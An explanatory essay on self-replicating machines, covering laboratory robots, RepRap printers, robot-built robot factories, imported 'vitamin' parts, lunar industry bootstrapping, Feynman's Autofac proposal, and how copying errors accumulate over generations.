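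At Cornell, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues built robots from cubes about 10 cm on a side, and reported them in a 2005 *Nature* paper also called *Self-Reproducing Machines*. Each cube weighed 625 grams and contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. Its two halves swivelled against each other, so a stack of cubes could bend. According to the university's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a stack of four bent over and set its top cube on the table. The remaining three then fetched more cubes and added them to the new stack. The new robot had to stand itself up partway through, because one robot could not reach over another of the same height. Making a copy took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The cubes drew power through contacts in the table.

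Lipson thought replication was a matter of degree, and his group proposed a broader measure than Chirikjian's. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) describes a score that falls if the copy is imperfect, if the machine needs much outside help or special surroundings, or if the machine is very simple. The cubes would score lower because they need the table and the feeding stations. *Machines making other machines* (2005) reports that engineers at MIT tried to remove the need for one such kind of help, the orderly supply of parts, by getting a machine to replicate correctly from parts that arrive at random.

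Another MIT group, led by Neil Gershenfeld, wants to build large structures with robots that make more robots. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) explains why this would help. If a single robot builds a solid cube from small blocks, a cube twice as wide takes 16 times as long to build, because it has eight times as many blocks and each trip is twice as far. If the robot first makes more robots, with their number proportional to the cube's width, the factor falls to eight. If some of the new robots are also larger and carry bigger blocks, it falls to four.

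In that work, the copying happened only in simulation. The group built the hardware from commercial servo motors and circuit boards ordered from a supplier, but the magnetic joints were too weak. Gershenfeld told MIT News, in *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*, that the group was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another that walks away.

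Two years later, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld described a robot that assembled a copy of itself with some help from people. They replaced the magnetic joints with solder that small heaters melt and let set again, which takes about six minutes a joint. The robot moves like an inchworm and consists of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. It stacked eight more modules into a second robot, which moved itself within reach so that the first could add the last few. A person handed over each module and wired power to the new robot. The two robots then built a small beam together. In a separate test of walking on a lattice of blocks, the robot failed 7.1% of the time, mainly because it could not detect a bad step. Zewe (2026), in *Robotically assembled building blocks could make construction more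 efficient and sustainable*, reports that MIT researchers were studying robots of this kind for putting up simple buildings.

The latest demonstration, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), comes from a group at Columbia that includes Lipson. It used a single type of module with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. A robot of three or five modules crawled about and picked up the same number of spare modules. The spares folded from a flat sheet into the shape of the parent, and a programmed jerk broke the magnetic bond between the two robots. Because the modules carried batteries, they didn't need a powered table as the Cornell cubes did. The work is a step back in autonomy from Suthakorn's robot of 2003, because a person chose every step and turn. Each shape had only one successful run.

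None of these robots copied its own instructions, which came inside the supplied parts or from an outside computer or person. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) gets closer to von Neumann's full scheme, but only in a computer simulation. Six kinds of small machine, all made from five types of block, sort loose blocks, copy an instruction tape and build from it. The simulation leaves out gravity and assumes that glued blocks never come apart. Researchers have had more success with living material. The xenobots in Brown's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, tiny living robots made of frog cells, gather loose cells into new xenobots, but each supplied part is a living cell, which is far more complex than a servo motor.

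### A printer that prints printers

RepRap, an open-source project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, developed a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts by laying down melted plastic in layers. People do all the assembly. The project's stated aim is a machine that lets its owner make another one for somebody else.

*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells) documents the first copy of a RepRap printer. An early RepRap printed a set of its own parts, and people assembled these into a working printer, which then printed one of its own parts. The copy could therefore do the same kind of work as the original, though it printed only one part rather than a full set. The design then spread, and Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. No laboratory robot has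 multiplied on that scale. RepRaps did because thousands of people wanted one, bought the parts that weren't printed and assembled the machine.

The share of its own parts that a RepRap prints depends on the model and on how the parts are counted. RepRap has given a figure of 70%. Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer* lists a 2015 model, the Snappy 1.1c, which printed 86 of its 110 pieces, or 78%, from 2.4 kg of plastic. For a later model, RepRap's *Snappy 3* gives 79%, or 85% if the cable chains, the jointed plastic guides that hold the wires, are included. Including the chains does not change how much the printer depends on suppliers. Sells left fasteners out of his count.

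These percentages also count a plastic bracket and a motor as one piece each. A RepRap cannot print its motors or chips, among other parts, and it needs plastic filament that somebody else has made. The project has demonstrated printed electrical circuits and hopes to print transistors, but its plans for the next versions exclude chips. By Chirikjian's measure, printing more brackets would barely change the result, because the most complex part would still be a bought chip.

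### Factories where robots build robots

Commercial factories handle far more parts than any laboratory robot, and some have a reputation as places where robots build robots. An early example was the plant Fanuc announced in 1980, with about 100 human supervisors. "Supervisors" could have meant anything from people watching screens to people doing the jobs the robots could not do. Fanuc also makes motors and machine-tool controllers, so it made more of its robots' parts itself than is usual, but it still needed steel and chips from other companies.

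UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026, with a stated capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. Reports describe robots assisting with logistics, assembly and testing, which is much less than running the plant. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* gives the company's 2026 target as 10,000 full-size humanoids. Even at full capacity from its first day, the Liuzhou plant could have made only about a third of that number by the end of the year. KrASIA also reports a joint venture with the chip developer MetaX to develop and produce chips for robots. That would give UBTECH more control over its chips, but they would still be made in a chip plant rather than on the humanoid line.

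A line in Foshan makes humanoids for another Chinese company, Leju Robotics. Shenzhen Government Online describes it as China's first automated production line with a capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every 30 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take 5,000 hours, or nearly 14 hours a day all year. The 30 minutes is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to make one. Assembly alone takes two hours at Leju's pilot line in Shenzhen.

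The industry blog Xpert.Digital reports that autonomous vehicles carry the work between stations in Foshan, while people wire the sensitive electronics, adjust the workstations and clamp finished robots into the test harness. It concludes that the line is a modern factory with skilled workers, not a plant where robots build robots. If this is accurate, automation has gone furthest in moving and joining rigid parts, and people still do the fiddly and irregular jobs, such as wiring. Gershenfeld's group avoided most wiring by designing blocks that carry power and data through their structure, but a person still had to connect the new robot's power. A self-replicating factory would need robots that can do the wiring or products designed without any.

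People have also described the Chinese carmaker XPENG's humanoid production line and the German company Agile Robots' factory as robots building robots. Without a list of the parts that suppliers deliver, such a description is only a claim about assembly, because a line could use robots for all its assembly work and still receive every motor, battery and computer ready-made.

Even if humanoids from Liuzhou did all the work in a second plant, other companies would still have to make its conveyors, test rigs and machine tools, as with Fanuc's plant. A capacity of 10,000 robots a year is therefore poor evidence of closure, and the goods delivered to the plant are better evidence. If it brings in finished computers, that limits how far it can replicate itself, however many of its workers are robots.

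## Vitamin parts that must be brought in from outside

A vitamin part is a part or material that a self-replicating system needs but cannot make and must import, such as a finished computer delivered to a robot factory. The name comes from nutrition. Freitas and Merkle point out that humans can reproduce but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves. They don't regard using ready-made parts as cheating, because virtually every known replicator relies on inputs it cannot synthesise, and they add that this need can also serve as a safeguard.

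Whether a part is a vitamin depends on the factory and sometimes on the price. A machine shop without a furnace has to import steel that a steelworks could make itself. Freitas and Zachary also count parts that a lunar factory might be able to make but that would cost too much to make there at first, such as ball bearings and precision instruments. A factory that imports parts only because of cost is less dependent than it looks, since losing its supplier might slow its copying without stopping it.

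### The estimates of 90 to 96%

The best-known figures for vitamin parts come from three studies of space manufacturing in 1979 and 1980. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, these studies show that 90 to 96% closure is attainable, which leaves 4 to 10% to import. At 96% closure, a space factory would need a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth as one that imported everything.

*Off Planet Industry* (Smith, 1980) describes one of the three, an MIT design for a factory in orbit. The factory would make the components of one large solar power satellite a year, about 100,000 tons, mostly from lunar materials. About 4,900 tons of its yearly inputs would come from Earth, and another 3,400 tons of parts from Earth would go into the satellite during final assembly. Parts for klystrons, the vacuum tubes that generate the satellite's microwave beam, would make up 3,500 of the 4,900 tons. The rest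 would be parts for power converters, plastic tape, foaming agents and 21 tons of dopants, the trace elements that turn silicon into a working solar cell.

None of these factories would have replicated itself. The MIT figure of roughly 90% applies to the satellite, which is mostly silicon, glass and aluminium in repeated patterns. The factory itself had about 60 types of machine, which the team costed as purchases, and a crew of 440, including 170 people for maintenance and repair. A copy of the factory would have needed all those machines, including their motors, bearings, sensors and controls, so its import share could have been much higher than the satellite's. However, the team started from a satellite designed for manufacture on Earth, and Smith thought a redesign would make it easier to build in space. The 4 to 10% is therefore a plausible starting figure for a replicator, although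 nobody derived it from a replicator design.

### Mass, value and difficulty

The NASA team described a measure of dependence called the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of supplies from outside divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication requires. It is zero for a factory with full closure. For other factories, the result depends on what counts as an input. The NASA lunar factory would process about 4,500 tons of soil to make a 100-ton copy. If it also imported 4 tons of vitamins, they would be 4% of the copy's mass but less than 0.1% of the total input.

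Mass is the right measure for launch costs, but it does not show the kind of dependence that Turyshev warned about. The MIT design would have needed 21 tons of dopants for 44,000 tons of solar cells. The dopants were less than 0.05% of the mass, but the cells would not have worked without them.

Value is a better guide than mass, because the price of a part reflects the labour and equipment needed to make it. Suppose a 100 kg robot contains 98 kg of metal parts worth $10 a kilogram and 2 kg of electronics worth $1,000 a kilogram. The electronics are 2% of the robot by mass and 67% by value. But price can also understate how hard a part is to make. A chip may be cheap because a plant that cost billions makes huge numbers of them, and a factory would have to copy that plant to make its own chips.

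Manufacturing difficulty is the most relevant measure for closure, though it has no agreed unit. For chips, Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of the production machine's mass to its product's mass at about 35,000. At that ratio, a gram of chips corresponds to about 35 kg of machinery, not counting the plants that supply pure silicon and process gases. A gram of chips can depend on more industry than a ton of steel, because a chip plant needs steel, glass, pumps, very pure chemicals and chips of its own, whereas people made steel for centuries before anyone could make a chip.

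Making a handful of chips also requires nearly the same machinery and processes as making millions, so chipmaking is a much heavier burden for a small seed factory than for a large industry.

### Imports grow as fast as the factory

A small import share does not stay small in absolute terms. If a seed of mass *M* doubles *n* times and a share *v* of each copy is vitamins, total imports after the seed are:

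*imports* = *v* × *M* × (2ⁿ − 1)

For a 100-ton seed with 4% vitamins, the first doubling requires 4 tons of imports. After 20 doublings, the stock is about 105 million tons and total imports have reached 4.2 million tons, half of them for the last doubling.

Cutting the vitamin share from 4% to 0.4% lowers total imports after 20 doublings from 4.2 million tons to about 420,000, but only 3.3 more doublings bring them back to 4.2 million. If the supply of vitamins cannot expand, exponential growth has to end. With 1,000 tons of vitamins a year and a 4% share, the industry can add at most 25,000 tons of new factory a year, however large it already is. Worn-out vitamins also need replacing, so if they last five years, 1,000 tons a year can sustain at most 125,000 tons of factory.

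One option is to carry a stock of vitamins from the start. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a space probe that would make its mechanical parts from metal it collected and fit each copy with an electronics module brought from Earth. The probe would have a mass of under 100 kg, not counting the stored parts for future copies. It could replicate only until the modules ran out.

### Raising closure one generation at a time

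Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose reducing imports as the industry grows. The first machines sent to the Moon would weigh 7.7 tons and would be unable to copy themselves. They would make a cruder second generation, and each generation after that would make a more advanced one. The plan resembles repeating industrial history from roughly 18th-century machines onward, except that people on Earth would supply the knowledge and the electronics.

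| Generation | Mass compared with the same machine from Earth | Electronics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Same | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2 | 2.5 times | Arrive as finished boxes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Boxes still arrive, and the Moon makes crude components |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% made on the Moon, with imported chips |
| 4 | Same | 95% made on the Moon, which also builds chipmaking machines |
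| 5 | Same | 99% made on the Moon, including chips |
| 6 | Same | 100% made on the Moon |

Machines in generations 2 to 3 are heavier because their alloys are weaker, so parts have to be thicker. A machine that is 2.5 times as heavy takes about 2.5 times as long to make at the same output.

In the fastest version of the model, with generations two years apart, people land 41 tons on the Moon in total, and the sixth generation has up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. In a slower version, which takes about 20 years, the industry works at half its maximum rate and stays near 100 tons for much of the time. It needs 12 tons from Earth and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The slower version needs much less launch mass because the industry stays small while it still depends on imports.

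Electronics make up about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tons, or 5%. If they kept that share and all came from Earth, a 40,000-ton industry would contain 2,000 tons of electronics, almost 50 times the total mass landed in the fast version. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. They would also drop the requirement that each site be able to copy itself. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, so the other sites wouldn't need their own chip plants but would depend on that laboratory.

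The model gives good reasons for raising closure early, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could do so, because the percentages in the table are targets that the team put into the model. The team budgeted 80 tons of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories and other facilities, but it did not work out how a line that makes simple components could progress to making lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It expected advances in robotics to make this possible.

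The timetable is also sensitive to ordinary assumptions. The main runs assume that each 3D printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speed, each generation might have to work for up to ten years. The team expected casting to make up the difference. If solar power is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If the robots work at a third of the expected speed, the mass that must be landed rises from 41 to about 83 tons. People on Earth would operate the early robots remotely, so the industry would import labour as well as electronics until the robots could work on their own.

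### The Autofac

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) proposes a much smaller system for use on Earth. The Autofac is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs about 50 kg and is full of robot arms and miniature machine tools. It uses 3 kW of electricity and has a wireless link to a data centre, where most of the AI that directs it would run. Someone feeds in 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and in about five weeks the Autofac builds a copy of itself and fills a can with scrap and used lubricant.

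The Autofac's inputs are 92% steel by mass, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% other items, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation, tungsten welding tips and all the electronics. At first all of these come from outside, even the steel, and the Autofac contributes only the machining and assembly. Later, groups of Autofacs would build wind turbines and a steel mill, after which each copy would need only a "starter pack" of about 1 kg of non-steel parts.

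Feynman bases the five weeks on an estimate that one machinist would need about a year to build a machine shop. An ordinary shop weighs 6,250 kg and fills 125 cubic metres. Shrinking every dimension to a fifth gives a 50 kg shop that fills one cubic metre, and he assumes that machines a fifth of the size do the job in a fifth of the time. The Autofac also works around the clock, which makes it four times faster, but he doubles the time because robot arms are clumsier than people. The total is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year, which is about five weeks. He acknowledges that this is too short if he has forgotten a machine that toolmakers depend on.

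In his most ambitious scenario, a single Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic multiplies to a thousand after one year and a billion after three. By then, people have delivered a billion 1 kg starter packs, or a million tons of vitamins. Half of the packs would have to arrive during the last five weeks, at about 14 million a day. The packs also seem to leave out the lubricant, which makes up 6% of a 60 kg package. Each copy needs 3.6 kg of it, or 3.6 million tons for a billion copies, unless someone makes or recycles it on the island.

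Human help would run short in the same way. The AI would ask people about problems it couldn't solve, but each time the number of Autofacs doubled, the help available to each would halve. Feynman wants the AI to learn from every answer so that no Autofac asks the same question twice, but he says he doesn't know how that updating would work.

Several engineers who discussed the proposal with Feynman thought he had underestimated the vitamins. One objected to measuring them by mass and suggested using sale value or the number of workers instead. Steel is cheap because it is easy to transform, so a machine that mainly shapes steel leaves most of the difficult work to others. Feynman replied that he had taken the proportions from the American economy as a whole, and that the vitamins really are a tiny fraction of the mass, though far more valuable per kilogram. His reply supports the 2% figure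 as a share of mass but does not address the objection about value. The United States also imports many of its electronics, so its industry is not a self-sufficient model to scale down. A billion starter packs at $500 each would cost $500 billion, and Feynman agrees that the price would have to fall a long way.

Another objection was that simplification makes products worse or more expensive. Manufacturers use plastic casings and carbide cutting tools because these save money, and a factory that gives them up will struggle to compete with ordinary industry. Feynman answered that an Autofac only has to produce more value than it consumes, and that beyond that point he cares more about faster copying than efficiency. This holds only if the simpler machines copy themselves quickly. His estimate of a year's labour is based partly on current prices for machine tools, whose makers can use all the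 specialised equipment he wants to do without.

An engineer with experience of automated machining thought that a system able to make almost any metal part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 years of work, and that it still could not make all of its own parts. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, wire drawing needs dies that are hard to make on a lathe, and circuit boards, plastics and lubricants each need their own industry. Some critics also doubted that the AI of 2024 could keep track of such a long job, though that objection has weakened more since then than the ones about materials. One of the sceptics thought that an Autofac with imported electronics was already technically feasible, and would have been for decades under remote control, but doubted that it would be profitable.

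### Substitutes and what they cost

Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, wants designers to rely on standard parts, as do von Tiesenhausen and Darbro. Feynman similarly proposes using only four sizes of machine screw. The harder cases are parts whose performance depends on an unusual material or very high precision.

**Cutting tools.** Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and have to be replaced. Feynman would go back to hardened tool steel, which the factory can soften when worn, cut to a new edge and harden again. But high-speed steel, the kind that keeps its edge when hot, contains uncommon metals, so the factory would have to import alloying elements instead of tools. High-speed steel also cuts more slowly than carbide. If cutting takes half of a five-week copying time and becomes three times slower, copying takes ten weeks.

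**Bearings.** The Autofac would grind its own ball bearings, so it would also have to copy the specialised machine that grinds them. Feynman says metal 3D printing would not avoid this, because the powder costs more than most of the parts it could make and printing cannot produce good ball bearings. One engineer suggested hydrostatic bearings, in which a film of pressurised oil holds the moving surfaces apart. These need no hardened balls, but they do need pumps, seals and a constant supply of oil. He would use the same oil to drive the machines, which saves on electric motors and power electronics but wastes more energy.

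**Lubricants.** Oil is easy to buy on Earth but hard to make without a chemical industry. The British Interplanetary Society's *Extraterrestrial 3D Printing & In-Situ Utilisation To Sidestep Launch Costs* mentions silicone oils and plastics made from lunar volatiles, which escape as gas when lunar material is heated. Silicones contain carbon, which is scarce in ordinary lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues expect to get carbon from ice at the lunar poles, so a factory using silicone oil would depend on that ice or on deliveries from it. Recycling reduces the need for fresh oil but requires more equipment, and some oil is still lost.

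**Magnets and motors.** Strong permanent magnets usually contain neodymium, and magnetising them takes a large coil with a very high current. Motors can use electromagnets instead. *Progress Towards a Lunar Self-Replicating Machine* (Ellery, 2015) describes prototypes of a universal motor, a common type that needs no permanent magnets. Each module has a core of thin iron layers, an insulating bobbin and a coil. But the coils that replace the magnets draw current whenever the motor runs, and the brushes that feed current to the rotating part wear out.

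Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, treats the 3D-printed motor as the key to a self-replicating machine on the Moon because, he argues, diggers, printers, milling machines and robot arms are all arrangements of motors plus a controller. His group has printed motor cores, but the small motor shown in Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* was only partly printed. A motor made entirely from lunar materials would remove one important vitamin, but the controller would still be missing.

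**Chips.** In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Ellery considers it impossible to make solid-state computers from lunar resources. The Moon lacks common chipmaking reagents, and chipmaking needs extreme temperatures, tightly controlled conditions and extremely expensive plants. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. Both papers propose using vacuum tubes instead, which switch or amplify a current by controlling a stream of electrons between metal electrodes. A tube needs only a few materials, mainly nickel, tungsten, glass and kovar, an alloy used for the wiring.

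Even this short list includes a scarce element, tungsten. Average soil from the lunar maria holds only 0.358 parts per million of it. If tungsten made up a ten-thousandth of a factory's mass, the extraction ratio would be about 300, compared with 45 for the whole NASA design. Ellery therefore proposes to take the tungsten and nickel from nickel-iron meteorites, which would have to be found first. The MIT team's largest import was also parts for vacuum tubes, so a simple list of materials does not guarantee that a part is easy to make. The comparison is not exact, because the MIT tubes were klystrons, which handle far more power than a computer's tubes.

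The greater drawback of vacuum tubes is size. ENIAC, a 1940s American computer, had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tons, covered about 170 square metres and used 150 kW. At the same mass and power per tube, and with one tube for each logic gate, a basic control chip with 2,200 gates would weigh about 3 tons and draw 19 kW. A modern computer with 500 million gates would weigh about 700,000 tons and draw over 4 GW, whereas the whole NASA seed was planned to weigh 100 tons and run on 1.7 MW.

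Ellery accepts that a conventional computer made of vacuum tubes would be far too big, and proposes analogue neural networks instead. These represent numbers as voltages, do arithmetic directly in the circuit and tolerate inaccurate components. The mathematical result he cites guarantees a network with fewer layers than the equivalent logic circuit, but the network may need slightly more units than the circuit has gates, so the result does not establish a saving in size. His group has used a trial network to steer a small rover. One of the circuits he simulated had two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, which may be enough to control a motor or avoid a rock.

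A computer built from vacuum tubes could not come close to running a large AI model. Less advanced chips would sacrifice less performance than tubes, and Metzger and colleagues expect the first chips made on the Moon to have fewer transistors than those from Earth. But making them still requires a chip plant.

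## Copying errors over many generations

When a factory makes the parts for its copy, any inaccuracy in its machines can affect those parts, which the copy then uses to make the next factory. How long a line of factories can last therefore depends on replication fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches its parent in design, dimensions and performance. Chips from an outside supplier don't inherit these errors, so they are as good in the hundredth factory as in the first. Errors can enter through the digital design or the physical parts, and the remedies are different.

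### Errors in the design

A digital file is easy to copy accurately because each bit has only two permitted values. A circuit reads a slightly weak 1 as a 1 and writes it out at full strength, so small disturbances do not build up. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes the physicist Chiara Marletto's result that, unless the laws of physics already contain the design of a complex object, the object can reproduce accurately only if it carries instructions in a form that allows very accurate copying. The copying depends on the physical form of the symbols, not their meaning, as with the copier in von Neumann's machine.

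Some errors will still occur, and a checksum can detect them. The parent computes a short number from the whole file and sends it with the file. The offspring repeats the computation on the file it received, and a different result reveals an error. A random error has about one chance in 18 billion billion of going undetected by a 64-bit checksum.

Error-correcting codes also repair the damage. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* reviews codes that a lunar replicator could use. The simplest method is to keep three copies of the file and take a majority vote on each bit, which triples the storage. If one bit in a million is wrong in each copy, and the errors are independent, about three bits in a trillion will be wrong after the vote. A Reed-Solomon code of the type that spacecraft use adds only 14% to the storage, with 32 check symbols for every 223 symbols of data, and can repair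 up to 16 damaged symbols in each block.

Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, and they would like one in a million billion. Each copy of the NASA lunar factory's 272-billion-bit description would contain about 272 errors at the routine rate, while only about one copy in 3,700 would contain any at the rate they would like. Further layers of coding could reduce the rate again, because the error rate falls exponentially as the resources used for coding grow linearly.

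The circuits that do the checking can also fail. Von Neumann proposed duplicating components and taking majority votes throughout the computer. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) explains that this works only if each component's fault rate is below a threshold. Below that threshold, the redundancy required grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, so a much bigger computer needs only slightly more redundancy. The paper also describes a self-reproducing network of simple artificial neurons and calculates that, at one noise level, a copying run of 1.66 million steps has at most about a six in ten million chance of failure.

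### Errors in the parts

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that a line of machines can deteriorate over generations even if its software never changes. Cutting, weighing, soldering and welding all have limited accuracy, and the results become the next generation's tools. A checksum can confirm that the drawing calls for a 20 mm shaft, but a person or machine still has to measure the shaft.

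Some defects can pass from parent to offspring without appearing in the instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who noted that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold.

Suppose each factory uses its own guide rail as the pattern for the next factory's rail, and each copy adds an independent random error with a typical size of *s*. Some errors cancel out, so the spread after *n* generations is *s*√*n* rather than *sn*. If *s* is 0.01 mm, the spread after 100 generations is 0.1 mm. If each factory instead checks its rail against a fixed standard and corrects it, the spread stays near 0.01 mm however many generations pass.

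A consistent error builds up faster than a random one. If each machine makes its rails 0.002 mm longer than its parent's, the rails in the hundredth generation are 0.2 mm too long. Measuring them against a fixed standard would reveal the error, but comparing them with the parent's rails would show a difference too small to cause concern.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, simulated a two-jointed robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. A copy succeeded if every component was within tolerance. Because of the arm's geometry, placement errors could grow from one generation to the next until copying failed. When the arm used feedback to sense and correct its errors, the deterioration stopped. The simulation supports a more general result in the same work, that machines that make other machines usually produce offspring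 less able to reproduce than they are, but can avoid this loss above a certain threshold. The arm was far simpler than a factory, and it only had to place components, not make them.

### How precision survives copying

Toolmakers faced the same problem, and between about 1750 and 1840 they worked out ways to make precise tools with less precise ones. To make a flat plate, for example, a machinist coats one metal plate with dye, rubs it against another and scrapes away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates can match without being flat, because one may bulge where the other is hollow, so the machinist uses three plates and works on each pair in turn. Two hollow plates may both fit a bulging one, but they will not fit each other. All three pairs match only when all three plates are flat, so the machinist can make flat plates without having a flat one to start with.

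Angles have a similar built-in check, since the divisions of a circle must add up to 360 degrees, but length has none, because comparing parts with each other cannot show how long a millimetre is. A factory could take its unit of length from the wavelength of a stabilised laser, which is the same in every generation. But it would then have to make or import the laser and its instruments.

Chirikjian suggests symmetry as another check. In his example, a mould makes a casting, which is then used to make the next mould, so random flaws accumulate with each round. If the original part was symmetrical, the flaws will affect its matching areas differently, and the factory can use the known symmetry to correct them. For instance, a wheel with six identical spokes has six copies of the same length. A spoke that differs from the other five is probably faulty, and trimming all six to their average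 length reduces the random error to about 0.4*s*.

Checking for symmetry can't replace a fixed standard, though. If the metal shrinks as it cools and every spoke comes out 1% short, the wheel is still symmetrical and passes. Even the smaller random error accumulates to about 4*s* after 100 generations.

Chirikjian doubts that any method of correction would be enough. He expects compounded manufacturing errors to "almost always" reduce a machine's function over the generations. He doesn't mind this much, because multiplying the initial machinery by 10 to 100 would already be a tremendous help in space. He also thinks immortal machines that could evolve might have bad consequences. But he gives no rate of decline, and multiplying by 10 to 100 takes only three to seven doublings. His judgement is more convincing for castings copied from castings than for parts that a factory measures against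 a standard every time.

### How many copies have to work

Even if errors don't accumulate, a complex machine can have faults in many places. Suppose a factory has 10,000 parts that must all work, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty. The chance of a faultless copy is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If inspection catches 99% of the faulty parts and the factory replaces them, about 99% of copies are faultless.

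| Critical parts | Faultless copies without inspection | With one inspection that catches 99% of faults | With two independent inspections of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically none | 37% | 99% |

The last row is too pessimistic for the NASA lunar factory, because many of its million or so parts would not have been critical and repair robots could have replaced some of the critical ones later. The last column is too optimistic if the inspections aren't independent. For example, two cameras that run the same software may miss the same cracks.

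A line of factories can survive a great deal of scrap. If *p* is the probability that a copy works, *L* the working life of a factory and *T* the time it takes to make a copy, the number of factories grows only if:

*p* × *L* ÷ *T* > 1

A factory that lasts five years and makes one copy a year produces five copies. If 37% of them work, it leaves 1.85 working successors and the population grows. If 15% work, it leaves 0.75 and the population dies out. Low yield still wastes material, particularly vitamin parts, which the factory has to import. At 37%, it uses 2.7 sets of these parts for every working copy unless it can recover them from the failures.

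### Error thresholds

The survival condition treats *p* as constant. Biologists have studied what happens when errors are hereditary, so that faulty copies make more faulty copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated a limit on how much information a population can maintain at a given error rate. Suppose a sequence has *N* symbols and each symbol has a probability *u* of a copying error. A fraction (1 − *u*)^*N* of the copies is then correct, which is close to e^(−*uN*) when *u* is small. If the correct version reproduces σ times as fast as the faulty ones, it persists only if σ × e^(−*uN*) is greater than 1. This means that:

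*u* < ln σ ÷ *N*

When σ is about 2.7, the maximum error rate is one error per sequence. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives an origin-of-life example in which an error rate of 1% limits a sequence to about 100 units. For the NASA factory's 272 billion bits, the limit would be one error in 272 billion. The routine rate for space systems is about 270 times too high, and the rate that Ellery and Eiben want is thousands of times below the limit. This calculation assumes that every bit matters and that nothing corrects or rejects faulty copies.

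A population can survive crossing Eigen's threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows this with a model of two competing versions. In the case of machines, suppose the original design makes three copies in its life and half are correct, so it replaces itself 1.5 times on average. A faulty version makes only two copies, but it is less sensitive to further errors. If 90% of its copies work as well as it does, it replaces itself 1.8 times on average. The faulty version takes over, and the population keeps growing. Under the survival condition, extinction occurs only when every version replaces itself less than once.

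The error threshold also depends on how harmful the errors are. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, most studies of the threshold assume one best sequence and no fatal errors. If a factory does not start when its checksum is wrong, every detected design error would be fatal. Copies with those errors could not take over the population, but the population could die out if too few copies worked.

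Kowald's argument about space probes relies on a different theory, which the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed in 1963. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level. Kowald notes that living cells normally stay above this threshold. To explain why no alien replicators have turned up in the Solar System, he suggests that their builders would have chosen an accuracy below it.

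In his model, a probe's function after *n* generations is *q*^*n*, and copying takes longer as function declines. He assumes that each generation loses 5% of the previous generation's function, so *q* is 0.95, and that copying stops when function falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years. The number of generations depends heavily on the loss rate. With a loss of 1% per generation the line lasts 229 generations, and with 0.1% it lasts about 2,300.

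The model leads to collapse for any value of *q* below 1 because it includes no error correction. Kowald agrees that engineers could prevent the collapse by adding quality checks, but argues that nobody would want to pay for a probe that accurate. The builders have finite lives and resources, so they care most about nearby stars and quick results. Inspection takes time and equipment, and rejected parts have to be remade. The design that copies itself fastest would therefore be too inaccurate to be copied indefinitely.

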